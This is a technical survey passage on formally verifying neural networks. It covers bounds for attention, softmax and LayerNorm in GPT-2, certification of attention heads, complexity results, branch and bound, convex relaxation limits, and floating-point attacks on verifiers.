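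Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore build the network's contract from regions. They group nearby training inputs that share a label, then use a solver to try to prove that the network gives this label to every input in the region around the group. For the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, they started from about 2.7 million labelled inputs and proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of these the network always gives the right advice, and in the other 52 it never gives a particular piece of wrong advice. Under one contract, the network advises "clear of conflict" for every input within a distance of 0.28 from the point (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33), where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the five coordinates.

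The proof for the car is conditional because it does not cover red lights whose images fall outside every region. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose monitors that detect such images at run time and trigger a safe fallback. The monitor is then part of the safety argument, and the car's behaviour on these images depends on the fallback.

Later work has made contracts more expressive and the proofs easier to combine. *ScenicProver* (2025) writes assumptions and guarantees as formulas about how a system changes over time, and considers the probability that a run satisfies the contract. A run that violates the assumption counts as satisfying the contract, so a high probability can also mean that the assumption rarely holds. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses a neural network verifier to prove that the network meets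 a specification, and a theorem prover to show that the system is safe with any function that meets it. If the network is retrained, only the first proof has to be repeated.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are not enough if the interfaces between components do not preserve the meaning of the data. For example, the ACAS Xu contract applies to rescaled inputs. If a component sent the network the distance to the other aircraft in feet, both could satisfy their own contracts while the proof for the whole system failed.

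## Attention and normalisation

An analyst summarising an attention head needs transfer functions for operations that a ReLU network does not have: the query-key product, the softmax (the exponential formula from the first section), the weighted average of the values, and normalisation. Plain ranges become too wide to be useful on these operations, as gelisam found, mostly because they drop simple relations between the quantities.

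### Multiplying a query by a key

Queries and keys both vary with the input. To bound a product xy of two such quantities by linear functions, verifiers use the fact that (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) cannot be negative when lₓ and l_y are lower bounds on x and y. Multiplying out gives

$$xy \ge l_x y + l_y x - l_x l_y,$$

and three similar inequalities give a second lower function and two upper ones. When x and y lie in [−1, 1], both lower functions equal −1 at the point (0, 0), where the true product is 0.

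An attention score in GPT-2 is the sum of 64 products, each of a query entry and a key entry, and bounding them one at a time loses any cancellation between them. Suppose the query is (x, x) and the key is (y, −y), with x and y in [−1, 1]. The score is xy − xy = 0, but separate bounds on the two products give [−2, 2]. Multiplying the query and key weight matrices together first gives 0. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that, in the first layer of GPT-2 small, intervals computed from the combined matrix certified 52.3% of attention patterns, while CROWN, which is usually more precise, certified 43.5%.

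Attention scores that share a query also have terms that cancel when the analyst compares them. For example, if the query is q = 1 + 0.5ε₁ and the keys are k₁ = 2 + ε₂ and k₂ = 1 + ε₂, the difference between the scores is q(k₁ − k₂) = q. This lies in [0.5, 1.5], so the first score is always higher. Intervals can't prove this because they give overlapping ranges, [0.5, 4.5] for the first score and [0, 3] for the second. A zonotope bounds the difference more tightly but still can't prove it. It expands the first score to 2 + ε₁ + ε₂ + 0.5ε₁ε₂ and has to replace the nonlinear term ε₁ε₂ with a new symbol. It uses a different new symbol for the second score, so the two terms don't cancel and the difference comes out as [−0.5, 2.5]. A polynomial zonotope keeps ε₁ε₂, so the terms cancel and the answer is exact. However, its descriptions grow quickly, since multiplying two with h terms each gives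 about h² terms.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* presented the first robustness verifier for this architecture in 2020. In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) introduced DeepT, which extends zonotopes with rules for the dot product and the softmax. Its average certified radius was 28 times larger than the best earlier method's. More recently, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues bounded each product by quadratic functions, then took tangents to them, with adjustable parameters much like α-CROWN's slopes.

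Computational hardness limits how much bounds can improve. Ataei (2026) proved in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for one head with two tokens, if the query and a key both vary within boxes. If the score can move by an amount between about 1 and 2, no polynomial-time method can always get within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. When the query is fixed, the exact worst case can be computed in polynomial time, even with the softmax included. The difficulty therefore comes from the product of the query and key rather than from the softmax, which people often blame.

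### Turning scores into weights

If each score sⱼ lies in [lⱼ, uⱼ], the largest possible weight for key j occurs when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

$$a_j^{\max} = \frac{e^{u_j}}{e^{u_j} + \sum_{m\ne j} e^{l_m}}.$$

A softmax attention weight is largest when its own score is at its upper bound u and every other score is at its lower bound l. Swapping u and l gives the smallest weight. For three keys with scores in [0, 1], every weight lies in [0.155, 0.576]. These bounds are the tightest possible when each score is known only by its own interval.

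DeepT keeps more information by rewriting the softmax formula. According to the documentation of boundlab, a verification library that uses the same approach, weight i becomes 1/Σⱼ exp(xⱼ − xᵢ). The subtraction cancels terms that the scores share. The remaining operations are a sum and two functions of one variable, the exponential and the reciprocal. Both functions are convex on the relevant range, so a chord bounds each from above and a tangent bounds it from below.

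Some properties of attention can be proved without analysing the softmax. The softmax preserves order, so the key with the highest score also gets the highest weight. To prove that a head always attends most to a particular token, it is enough to show that this token's score always exceeds every other score.

### Averaging the values

If an analysis of an attention head with S tokens bounds each weight only by [0, 1] and each value by [−1, 1], multiplying and adding the intervals gives an output range of [−S, S]. With 1,024 tokens, that is [−1024, 1024]. The actual output must lie in [−1, 1] because it is a weighted average of the values, but the intervals don't capture the constraint that the weights add up to 1.

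Keeping this fact as a constraint also helps with comparisons. Suppose three weights satisfy

$$s_1 \in [0.45, 0.7],\qquad s_2 \in [0.2, 0.5],\qquad s_3 \in [0.2, 0.4].$$

Separate intervals cannot prove that s₁ is larger than s₂, because they allow s₁ = 0.45 and s₂ = 0.5. If the weights must add up to 1, the analyst can start all three at their lower bounds, which add up to 0.85, and give the remaining 0.15 to s₂. That is the worst case, and s₂ − s₁ is then 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.10. (*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* has a similar example, but its lower bounds already add up to 1, so only one set of weights is possible.)

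The constraint helps here only because the interval for s₂ was too wide. The other two weights sum to at least 0.65, so s₂ can't exceed 0.35, and with that bound separate intervals would have been enough. Each bound from the softmax formula above is attained by some actual set of weights, so the constraint adds nothing when those bounds are used to compare two weights.

Requiring the weights to add up to 1 gives much tighter bounds on quantities that depend on several weights, such as the output. Suppose the three keys with scores in [0, 1] have the values 11, 10 and 9. Separate weight intervals give an output between 4.7 and 17.3, and adding the constraint narrows this to [9.58, 10.42]. If the scores can vary independently, the true range is [9.64, 10.36].

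*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) showed how to compute that last range exactly. Raising a score pulls the average towards that key's value, so at the maximum every key with an above-average value has its highest score and every key with a below-average value has its lowest. After sorting K keys by value, only K + 1 combinations are left to try. With this step, a CROWN-based verifier could certify 77.8% of correctly classified images, up from 20.3%, on a small attention model that told handwritten zeros from ones, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel. For all ten digits, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%, even with the limit on changes lowered to 0.02.

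Rezazadeh and Davoodi also proved that no method can do better using only the score intervals and a fixed coefficient for each key. But in a real head, a token's score and value depend on the same vector. Suppose one key has score u and value 1 − u, with u in [−0.5, 0.5], and the only other key has score 0 and value 0. The first key's weight is at most 0.622 and its value is at most 1.5, so an analysis that treats them separately gives an upper bound of 0.93 on the output. In fact, the value is highest when the weight is lowest, and the output never exceeds 0.57.

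Ataei's method keeps this link by treating the products of weights and token changes as variables in a convex optimisation problem. Its error shrinks with the square of the radius, so halving the radius cuts the error to about a quarter, while the output's range only halves. On GPT-2 small, the bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Ataei perturbed the vectors after normalisation, so these figures don't include any error from that step.

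### LayerNorm

The normalisation step in GPT-2 is called LayerNorm. For a vector x with d coordinates, it computes

$$z_k = \frac{x_k - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(x) + 10^{-5}}}$$

and then applies the learned scale and shift. The division causes trouble whenever the computed intervals allow all the coordinates to be nearly equal, because the variance may then be close to zero.

Suppose LayerNorm is applied to an input with d = 2, where x₁ is in [0, 2] and x₂ is in [1, 3]. The numerator for the first coordinate is (x₁ − x₂)/2, which lies in [−1.5, 0.5]. The denominator can be as small as 0.0032, when x₁ = x₂. Dividing one range by the other gives about [−474, 158] for the output z₁, which actually stays between −1 and 1. The computed range is too wide because the division ignores the fact that the numerator is zero whenever the variance is zero. On BERT-tiny, a small language model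 with two layers, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports interval widths of around 10¹⁵ after this step. Some researchers remove LayerNorm before attempting a proof.

An identity helps here too. The normalised coordinates add up to 0 and their squares add up to at most d. If one coordinate equals t, the other d − 1 coordinates add up to −t, so their squares add up to at least t²/(d − 1). Therefore

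$$t^2 + \frac{t^2}{d-1} \le d, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad |t| \le \sqrt{d-1}.$$

In the example, this gives exactly [−1, 1]. In GPT-2 small, where d = 768, no normalised coordinate can exceed 27.7 in absolute value, however loose the earlier analysis was.

The paper tested both identities on a small two-layer transformer. With changes of up to 0.1 per coordinate, the average width of the output bounds was 4,481 without either identity, 656 with only the sum of the weights fixed, 8.3 with only the LayerNorm limit, and 7.6 with both. With changes of 0.01, fixing the sum reduced the width from 1.10 to 0.70 and the LayerNorm limit made no difference. The LayerNorm limit keeps the bounds from becoming extremely wide, but it holds for every possible input, so a bound that comes mainly from it gives little information about the effect of a particular perturbation.

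### What a head attends to

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* combines these ideas in constrained polynomial zonotopes, which are polynomial zonotopes whose symbols must also satisfy equations, such as the attention weights summing to 1. Claims about what individual heads do are usually based on particular inputs. The paper uses these zonotopes to check whether such claims still hold when every coordinate of every token's vector may change by up to a given radius.

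It addresses three questions about a head at a given position. The first is whether the same token, or the same k tokens, always receive the most attention. The second is whether a chosen set of tokens, called the evidence, always receives at least a given share of the attention. The third is how much the entropy of the attention weights, −Σ sⱼ log sⱼ, can vary. Entropy is low when one token receives most of the attention and high when the attention is spread evenly.

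The main test concerns the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues, who described that circuit, identified heads 0.1 and 0.10 (heads 1 and 10 of the first layer, numbered 0) as duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second occurrence of a name to the first. For the test, the researchers wrote 60 prompts with a repeated name and tried to certify which token received the most attention from the second occurrence. For combinations of heads, they required a certificate for every head on the same prompt.

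| Heads | Radius 0.0005 | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 57 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 0.1 | 1 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 0.1 and 0.10 | 1 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 | 60 of 60 | 59 of 60 | 45 of 60 |

At the smallest radius, head 0.10 has a certificate for 100% of the prompts and head 0.1 for 1.7%. Part of this gap is already visible on the unperturbed prompts, where head 0.10 showed the expected pattern 60 times and head 0.1 only 36 times, so the paper overstates its case when it describes the gap as invisible to single-input inspection. The certificates still add information, since head 0.1 has almost none even among those 36.

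A missing certificate may only mean that the bounds were too loose. On other GPT-2 inputs with a radius of 0.001, the method certified 70.2% of first-layer patterns, while an attack (random sampling plus gradient search) failed to change 72.7%. So the bounds are fairly tight in the first layer, and much of head 0.1's failure is probably due to patterns that can actually change. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) separates the two explanations more cleanly by constructing attention networks that are provably robust, so any failure to verify them comes from the verifier.

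The circuit results also cover only first-layer heads, so no head in the table feeds another. The researchers picked heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 because their attention had looked stable, so it is unsurprising that their certificates hold jointly. The results don't show that these heads contribute to the task.

The three questions can have different answers for the same head. On 30 prompts that ended with a repeat of their first token, head 10 kept its most-attended token in 73% of cases at a radius of 0.002 and kept enough attention on the evidence in all of them, but never met the entropy condition.

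An attention head can also be stable without being useful. In a toy transformer with 1,218 parameters and two heads, trained to find a marked token, the less useful head had the more stable attention pattern. Its top-attended token was certified in 97% of cases, against 72% for the other head, because it hardly responded to the input. Over 20 training runs, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% when the certificates were used to choose which head to remove, and 78.5% when the head with the smaller gradient was removed.

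### The error term in later layers

For later layers, the method does not pass descriptions from block to block, which had certified nothing in GPT-2's second layer. Instead, it approximates all the preceding blocks together by one linear function at the unperturbed input x₀:

$$f(x_0 + \delta) = f(x_0) + J\delta + r(\delta).$$

Here J is the matrix of derivatives at x₀. For an eight-token text in GPT-2 small, J has 6,144 columns, one per input coordinate. The method keeps the 128 largest columns as generators of a zonotope and adds the effect of the rest to the error term r. All tokens share noise symbols, so the errors they have in common can still cancel in the next attention layer.

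This works much better than the alternatives, although the certified share falls with depth and model size.

| Model and layer | Radius | Certified | Withstood attack | Intervals | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 26.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 small, third layer | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% | 21.9% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 10.7% | 0.8% |
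| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.001 | 13.5% | 83.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, and each text took about 45 minutes. The tests covered only three texts on this model and only one for the third layer of GPT-2 small.

Whether these certificates are proofs depends on how r is bounded. A sound bound must cover the largest change in the derivatives anywhere in the perturbed region. The paper instead computes the derivatives at 30 sampled points, takes the largest change, and multiplies it by a safety factor (1.5 for BERT-tiny and 2 for complete runs of GPT-2). The largest of 30 samples can be smaller than the true maximum, and no theorem guarantees that the safety factor makes up the difference. Results beyond the first layer are therefore not sound in the strict sense, although the paper states that "all certified results are sound". The first-layer test for the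 most-attended token needs no sampling and has an analytical proof.

The margin has already failed once. To certify GPT-2's next token, the method also samples how far the final scores of unlikely tokens can move. With a margin factor of 1.5 on those samples, it certified two predictions that an attack then changed. The researchers raised the factor to 2, which lowered the share of predictions certified at a radius of 0.002 from 54% to 40%. Their attacks then found no counterexample in 450 tests on final outputs (150 texts at three radii each). This is useful evidence, but they had chosen the new factor to remove the known failures on the same texts. Even with fresh texts, 150 successes would not rule out a failure rate of about 2%.

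The paper also offers an analytical fallback, which needs no sampling. It bounds the error by

$$|r_i| \le 2L\epsilon\sqrt{n},$$

where L is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, ε is the radius and n is the number of input coordinates. On a four-layer toy model with a radius of 0.005, this gives 1.15 after one layer and 124.68 after three, while the sampled estimates with their margin are 0.0046 and 0.061. The researchers take the small ratio as evidence that sampling is safe. It isn't, because a number far below a valid upper bound can still be below the true value. And the fallback could hardly replace the sampled estimate. The toy model has eight coordinates per token, so LayerNorm already limits each normalised coordinate to 2.65, and an allowance of 124.68 rules out almost nothing.

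Even the fallback may be too small. Near a vector whose coordinates are all equal, LayerNorm can magnify a change by 1/√10⁻⁵ ≈ 316 times the layer's learned scale. Each of the toy model's blocks contains two LayerNorms, yet the blocks' constants are only between 9.4 and 25.7. Unless the learned scales are tiny, constants this small are valid only if the variance of each LayerNorm's input stays well above zero.

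Some of the published figures also conflict with soundness. A sound method cannot certify a larger share of cases than withstands an attack. In the toy model's third query layer after the first, the method certified 85% of the most-attended tokens, but only 80% withstood attack. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, it certified the evidence condition in 95.4% of cases at a radius of 0.001, but only 89.0% withstood attack. At a radius of 0.005, it certified 85.4% and 44.8% withstood attack. According to the paper, the attack found perturbations that break the condition in cases the method had certified. Unless the two figures measure different things, those perturbations are counterexamples, and they affect a first-layer result that involves no sampled error term. The certificates for heads 0.1 and 0.10 use a different test, and their reported rates in that layer never exceed the share of cases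 that withstood attack.

### Radii and real words

The perturbations in these experiments are much smaller than the change from replacing one word with another. The researchers measured the distance from each of BERT-tiny's 30,522 token vectors to its nearest neighbour, as the largest difference in any coordinate. The smallest of these distances was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. The perturbation radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are therefore 3% to 7% of the smallest distance and 1% to 2% of the median. The researchers used similar radii for GPT-2 but did not measure its token vectors, so the comparison may not hold for that model. The certificates cover the small continuous changes that a gradient-based attack makes, but not word substitutions such as replacing "Mary" with "Anna".

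Certification can cover real word substitutions. Bonaert and colleagues certified transformers on long sequences in which any synonym could replace each word. Checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) searches for the largest radius at which a model remains robust, which covers every substitution within that radius.

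For a single head, Ataei gives an exact method. Suppose each position has a list of permitted tokens. With the query fixed, the head's output along some direction, Σ eˢʲhⱼ / Σ eˢʲ, exceeds a number λ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) > 0,$$

where hⱼ is the value of token j in that direction. Each term depends on one position only, so the analyst can pick the worst token for each position separately and then search for the largest λ that some combination can exceed. With ten other positions and five candidates for each, this takes 50 terms per λ instead of 9.8 million combinations. The analyst repeats the search for each candidate at the query position.

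In the first layer, the question about heads 0.1 and 0.10 is even simpler, because a score there depends only on the tokens at two positions. For each candidate query, the analyst checks whether the lowest score of the expected token exceeds the highest score of every other token. This check is exact, even with LayerNorm, because it runs the real operations on a finite list of tokens. In later layers, each vector depends on several tokens, so the positions no longer vary independently and the method is no longer exact.

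## Limits on precision, cost and numerical soundness

The analysis could not certify many of GPT-2's attention patterns, even though every attack on them failed. A better analysis could certify some of them, but several theorems limit how precise a fast analysis can be, and an exact one can take exponential time. Most proofs also assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after almost every operation.

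### The cost of exact answers

Reachability is the question of whether some input in a given set produces an output in another given set, such as the outputs that misclassify an image. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the exact solver of that name, showed that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proved that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer.

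The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about logical formulas. A formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. A simple way to turn a formula into a network is to make each variable an input in [0, 1], where 1 means true. The clause above becomes the sum s = x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ and the neuron ReLU(1 − s), which is 0 exactly when s is at least 1. If all inputs are 0 or 1, this happens exactly when the clause is true. Setting every variable to 0.5 would also make s large enough, so the network needs a penalty for fractions. The expression xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) works, because it is 0 at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. The output is

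$$o = \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s_j) + \sum_i \big(x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\big).$$

No clause or penalty term is negative, so o can reach 0 only if some truth assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether o stays above 0 could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

NP-completeness also requires every "yes" answer to have short evidence. The natural evidence is a violating input, but its coordinates are real numbers that might need a huge number of digits. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of the 2021 paper, proves a polynomial bound on the number of digits, which an earlier argument had left out. A proof of robustness corresponds to a "no" answer, which may have no short evidence.

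### Branch and bound

Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program finds the exact minimum of its output. If the signs of n inputs are undetermined, there are up to 2ⁿ possible combinations. Branch and bound analyses combinations separately only where analysing them together is too imprecise.

The verifier first bounds the output over the whole input set, using linear bounds or a similar method. It stops if it can prove the property from this bound or if it finds an input that violates the property. Otherwise it splits an undecided neuron into a negative and a positive case, as Lin and Hong did, and repeats the procedure on each.

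One split is enough to prove o ≥ 0.5 for Tsao's network with x₁ in [1, 2] and x₂ in [2, 3], where boxes alone gave o ≥ 0.44. The only undecided neuron is a₁ = ReLU(0.8x₁ − 0.7x₂), and splitting on the sign of its input removes the approximation there. If the input is negative, a₁ is 0 and o = 0.4a₂ is at least 0.64. If the input is positive, x₁ must be at least 1.75 because x₂ is at least 2. This raises the lower bound on a₂ from 1.6 to 2.05, and since a₁ is at most 0.2, o is at least 0.62.

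In a larger network, a branch can close while most of its neurons are still undecided. If every branch closes after ten splits, the proof has 1,024 cases, even if the network started with 300 undecided neurons. In the worst case, the verifier has to split on every undecided neuron. It still finishes if the final bounds take the sign conditions into account, as a linear program does. Researchers call such a verifier complete, meaning that it settles every question given enough time. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan et al., 2019) showed that earlier verification methods are special cases of this scheme.

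Some verifiers split the input ranges instead, and may never finish. Suppose a network computes x − x and the property is that the result is at least 0. On any piece [a, b], however small, boxes give a lower bound of a − b, which is below 0. The algorithm in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) avoids this by stopping once its upper and lower estimates of the minimum are within a chosen tolerance of each other.

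*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third, and all three combine fast bounds with some form of case splitting. NeuralSAT also records combinations of choices that led to a contradiction so that it does not try them again, a technique borrowed from solvers for logical formulas. The benchmarks included ACAS Xu, image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the 16-layer image classifier VGG-16. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT also support transformers, according to their developers. Time limits varied, but the limits for all the questions in one benchmark could total at most six hours.

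A correct answer earned 10 points, no answer earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 150, so guessing raised a tool's expected score only if the guess was more than 93.75% likely to be right. However, the organisers generally do not know the correct answers. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it, but if every tool wrongly declares the same network safe, none of them loses points.

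### Completeness of a domain

In abstract interpretation, completeness means something different. A transfer function f# is complete for an operation f if it loses nothing beyond what the domain's descriptions already lose:

$$\alpha(f(S)) = f^{\#}(\alpha(S)) \quad\text{for every set } S.$$

Soundness only requires an analysis to cover every possible result, whereas completeness also requires that it lose no precision by working with descriptions of the inputs instead of the inputs themselves. *Generalizing the Paige-Tarjan Algorithm by Abstract Interpretation* illustrates this with the signs of integers. Suppose the descriptions are "zero", "at most zero", "at least zero", ⊤ (any integer) and ⊥ (no integer). The analysis is complete for squaring, because the sign of a number determines the sign of its square. It is not complete for addition, because the sum of −1 and 1 is zero, but adding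 "at most zero" to "at least zero" gives ⊤. Adding a description to the domain can destroy completeness. With the extra description "positive", the analysis is no longer complete for squaring. The squares of −3 and 2 are both positive, but the analysis describes {−3, 2} as ⊤ and gives only "at least zero" for the squares.

In a domain like this, every operation f has a best transfer function, f^A = α ∘ f ∘ γ, which applies f to everything that a description covers and returns the tightest description of the results. If this function is not complete, no transfer function for f is, so *Making Abstract Domains Condensing* treats completeness as a property of the domain. The paper also restates the known result that computing a loop's least fixed point in a complete domain loses no further precision. But *Elusive but Coverable* (2026) describes completeness as a rare and ideal situation.

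Without it, the best transfer functions for two layers need not combine into the best one for both. For a layer g followed by a layer f,

$$\alpha \circ f \circ g \circ \gamma \;\sqsubseteq\; (\alpha \circ f \circ \gamma) \circ (\alpha \circ g \circ \gamma).$$

The right-hand side has an extra γ ∘ α in the middle, which replaces the values g can produce with everything their description covers. This is why intervals give [−1, 1] for x − x when x is in [0, 1]. Here g copies x into the pair (x, x), and f subtracts the second entry from the first. The tightest box containing all these pairs is the whole unit square, and differences over that square fill [−1, 1], so each step is as precise as boxes allow.

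### Networks that suit boxes

The amount of precision that boxes lose depends on how a network computes its function. On [0, 2], the networks

$$n_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) \quad\text{and}\quad n_2(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

both compute the smaller of x and 1. Boxes give [−1, 2] for n₁ and the exact range, [0, 1], for n₂.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proved that a network as convenient as n₂ exists for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. For any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network such that, for every box of inputs in the region, the interval computed by box analysis matches the function's true range to within δ at each end. According to Mirman and colleagues, *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) showed that two hidden layers are enough, and that translating an arbitrary network into such a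 form is NP-hard.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove an impossibility theorem for box analysis in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. Their example has three points on a line, labelled negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. Box analysis cannot prove any ReLU network correct at every distance below 1 from each point. A network that is correct at all those distances must output 0 at −1 and 1, where the regions around neighbouring points meet, because it is continuous. The theorem states that whenever a network gives the same output at two points, box analysis of some interval strictly between them includes that output. So for some interval inside (−1, 1), the analysis reports that the output may be 0, although it is always positive there.

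The following network comes as close as one likes. For a constant c from 0 up to but not including 1, let

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-c)}{1-c}.$$

It classifies all three regions correctly. On [−r, r], box analysis treats the two ReLUs as if both could be large at once, so it proves that f is positive only for r below (1 + c)/2. This bound is 0.5 for c = 0 and 0.99 for c = 0.98, but the latter requires weights of 50. No choice of c raises the bound to 1. The positive theorem allows an error δ, and a gap of any size between the regions leaves room for it, but the regions in the negative theorem have no gap between them.

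With one hidden layer, box analysis can fail even when there is a gap between the classes. Mirman and colleagues place points two apart with alternating labels and require the network to output exactly 1 or −1 at each. For any radius α up to 1, if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, box analysis cannot prove any one-hidden-layer ReLU network correct within α of every point. For α = 0.5, the threshold is nine points, and the universal theorem implies that box analysis can prove a deeper network correct for those nine.

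Mirman and colleagues offer their results as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at the time was about 60%, while ordinary networks exceeded 95%. But the three-point theorem applies only when regions touch, and robustness tests usually fix a small radius that leaves space between classes. The gap may instead arise because training fails to find the networks that the positive theorem proves exist, or because those networks are impractically large. The three-point theorem also depends on the activation function. If a network could compute |x| in a single step, boxes would give the exact range of 1 − |x| on every interval.

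### The convex barrier

Zonotopes and linear bounds both replace each ReLU with a convex set that contains its graph. The smallest such set for one ReLU is the triangle defined by y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ λx + μ. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) solved the resulting linear programs exactly to measure how much algorithms of this kind could improve. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. On MNIST and CIFAR networks, even the exact solutions did not significantly narrow the gap between the robustness that verifiers certified and the upper bound found by attacks.

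The barrier applies to methods that describe a ReLU's output using only the weighted sum that enters it. For example, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is the larger of x₁ and x₂. For inputs in [0, 1], the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the maximum is 1. The ReLU's output y also satisfies y ≤ 1 − x₂, and adding this inequality gives the exact bound. The triangle cannot express it because it uses only the difference x₁ − x₂. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses inequalities of this kind, and its fast algorithm verified more cases than the best possible method subject to the barrier.

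Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked whether a method could escape all such limits by treating every neuron in a layer together. Their counterexample has two inputs in [−1, 1] and the first layer

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5).$$

The remaining layers use four more ReLUs to compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. This output is at least 1 when either u₁ or u₂ is 0, and also when both are positive, because they then add up to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. But the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both occur, so any convex set that covers the first layer's outputs must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), where the final output would be 0. An analysis that passes one convex set from layer to layer therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, however precisely it handles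 each layer. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 makes the error 1,000 times as large.

Analysing several layers together does not help in general either. Mao and colleagues separate the two halves of the network with layers that only copy their inputs, adding enough of them that no group of jointly analysed layers spans both halves. This works against any method that jointly analyses a fixed fraction of the network's depth, if that fraction is less than 100%. A convex description of the whole network gives exact bounds, but computing it is as hard as the original problem.

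Branch and bound overcomes the barrier because it handles the two arms of the set separately. Although the example network's six ReLUs have up to 64 sign patterns, three cases are enough to prove the exact minimum: the input to u₁ is negative; it is positive and the input to u₂ is negative; or both are positive. Mao and colleagues also prove that the best layerwise relaxation never needs more cases than a method that treats neurons separately, although it takes longer on each case.

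The barrier is compatible with the universal theorem for boxes. The barrier shows that, for a given method, there is a network on which it fails, while the theorem shows that, for a given function, there is a network that suits the method. The theorem is therefore relevant to a developer who can still change the network, and the barrier to an auditor who has a finished model.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that for functions of several variables such as the maximum, no ReLU network allows an exact analysis by methods that treat neurons separately. Mao and colleagues prove that the best layerwise relaxation can be exact for any ReLU network on a given input set, once the network is rewritten to clip its output to the true range. They present this as something that single-neuron methods cannot do, but on one fixed input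 set even box bounds can do it. For x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, box bounds give [0, 2], and clipping narrows this to the exact range [0, 1]. The impossibility can hold only if the same network must also be exact on every smaller box. In any case, clipping does not help a verifier, because the true range must be known in advance.

### Rounding errors

All these theorems treat weights and activations as real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. In the 64-bit format, the numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

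Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors against MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They took an image for which MIPVerify had declared the network robust and darkened it until the verifier only barely declared the network robust. Among the permitted variations of the darkened image, they found the one with the smallest margin, then added random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, hoping that rounding would make the real network misclassify it. They tested 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing convolutions in the PyTorch library. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 32 of which used the fast Winograd algorithm, which has larger rounding errors.

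The attack needs an image at the edge of robustness, so it casts little doubt on certificates for ordinary images, but an attacker can choose the image. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds left a margin. An attacker who also designs the network can remove that margin. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one neuron's largest possible input is exactly 0 in real arithmetic, and made the classification depend on whether that neuron's output exceeds 10⁻⁷. CROWN certified the network as robust, but they found inputs that changed the classification in all five implementations.

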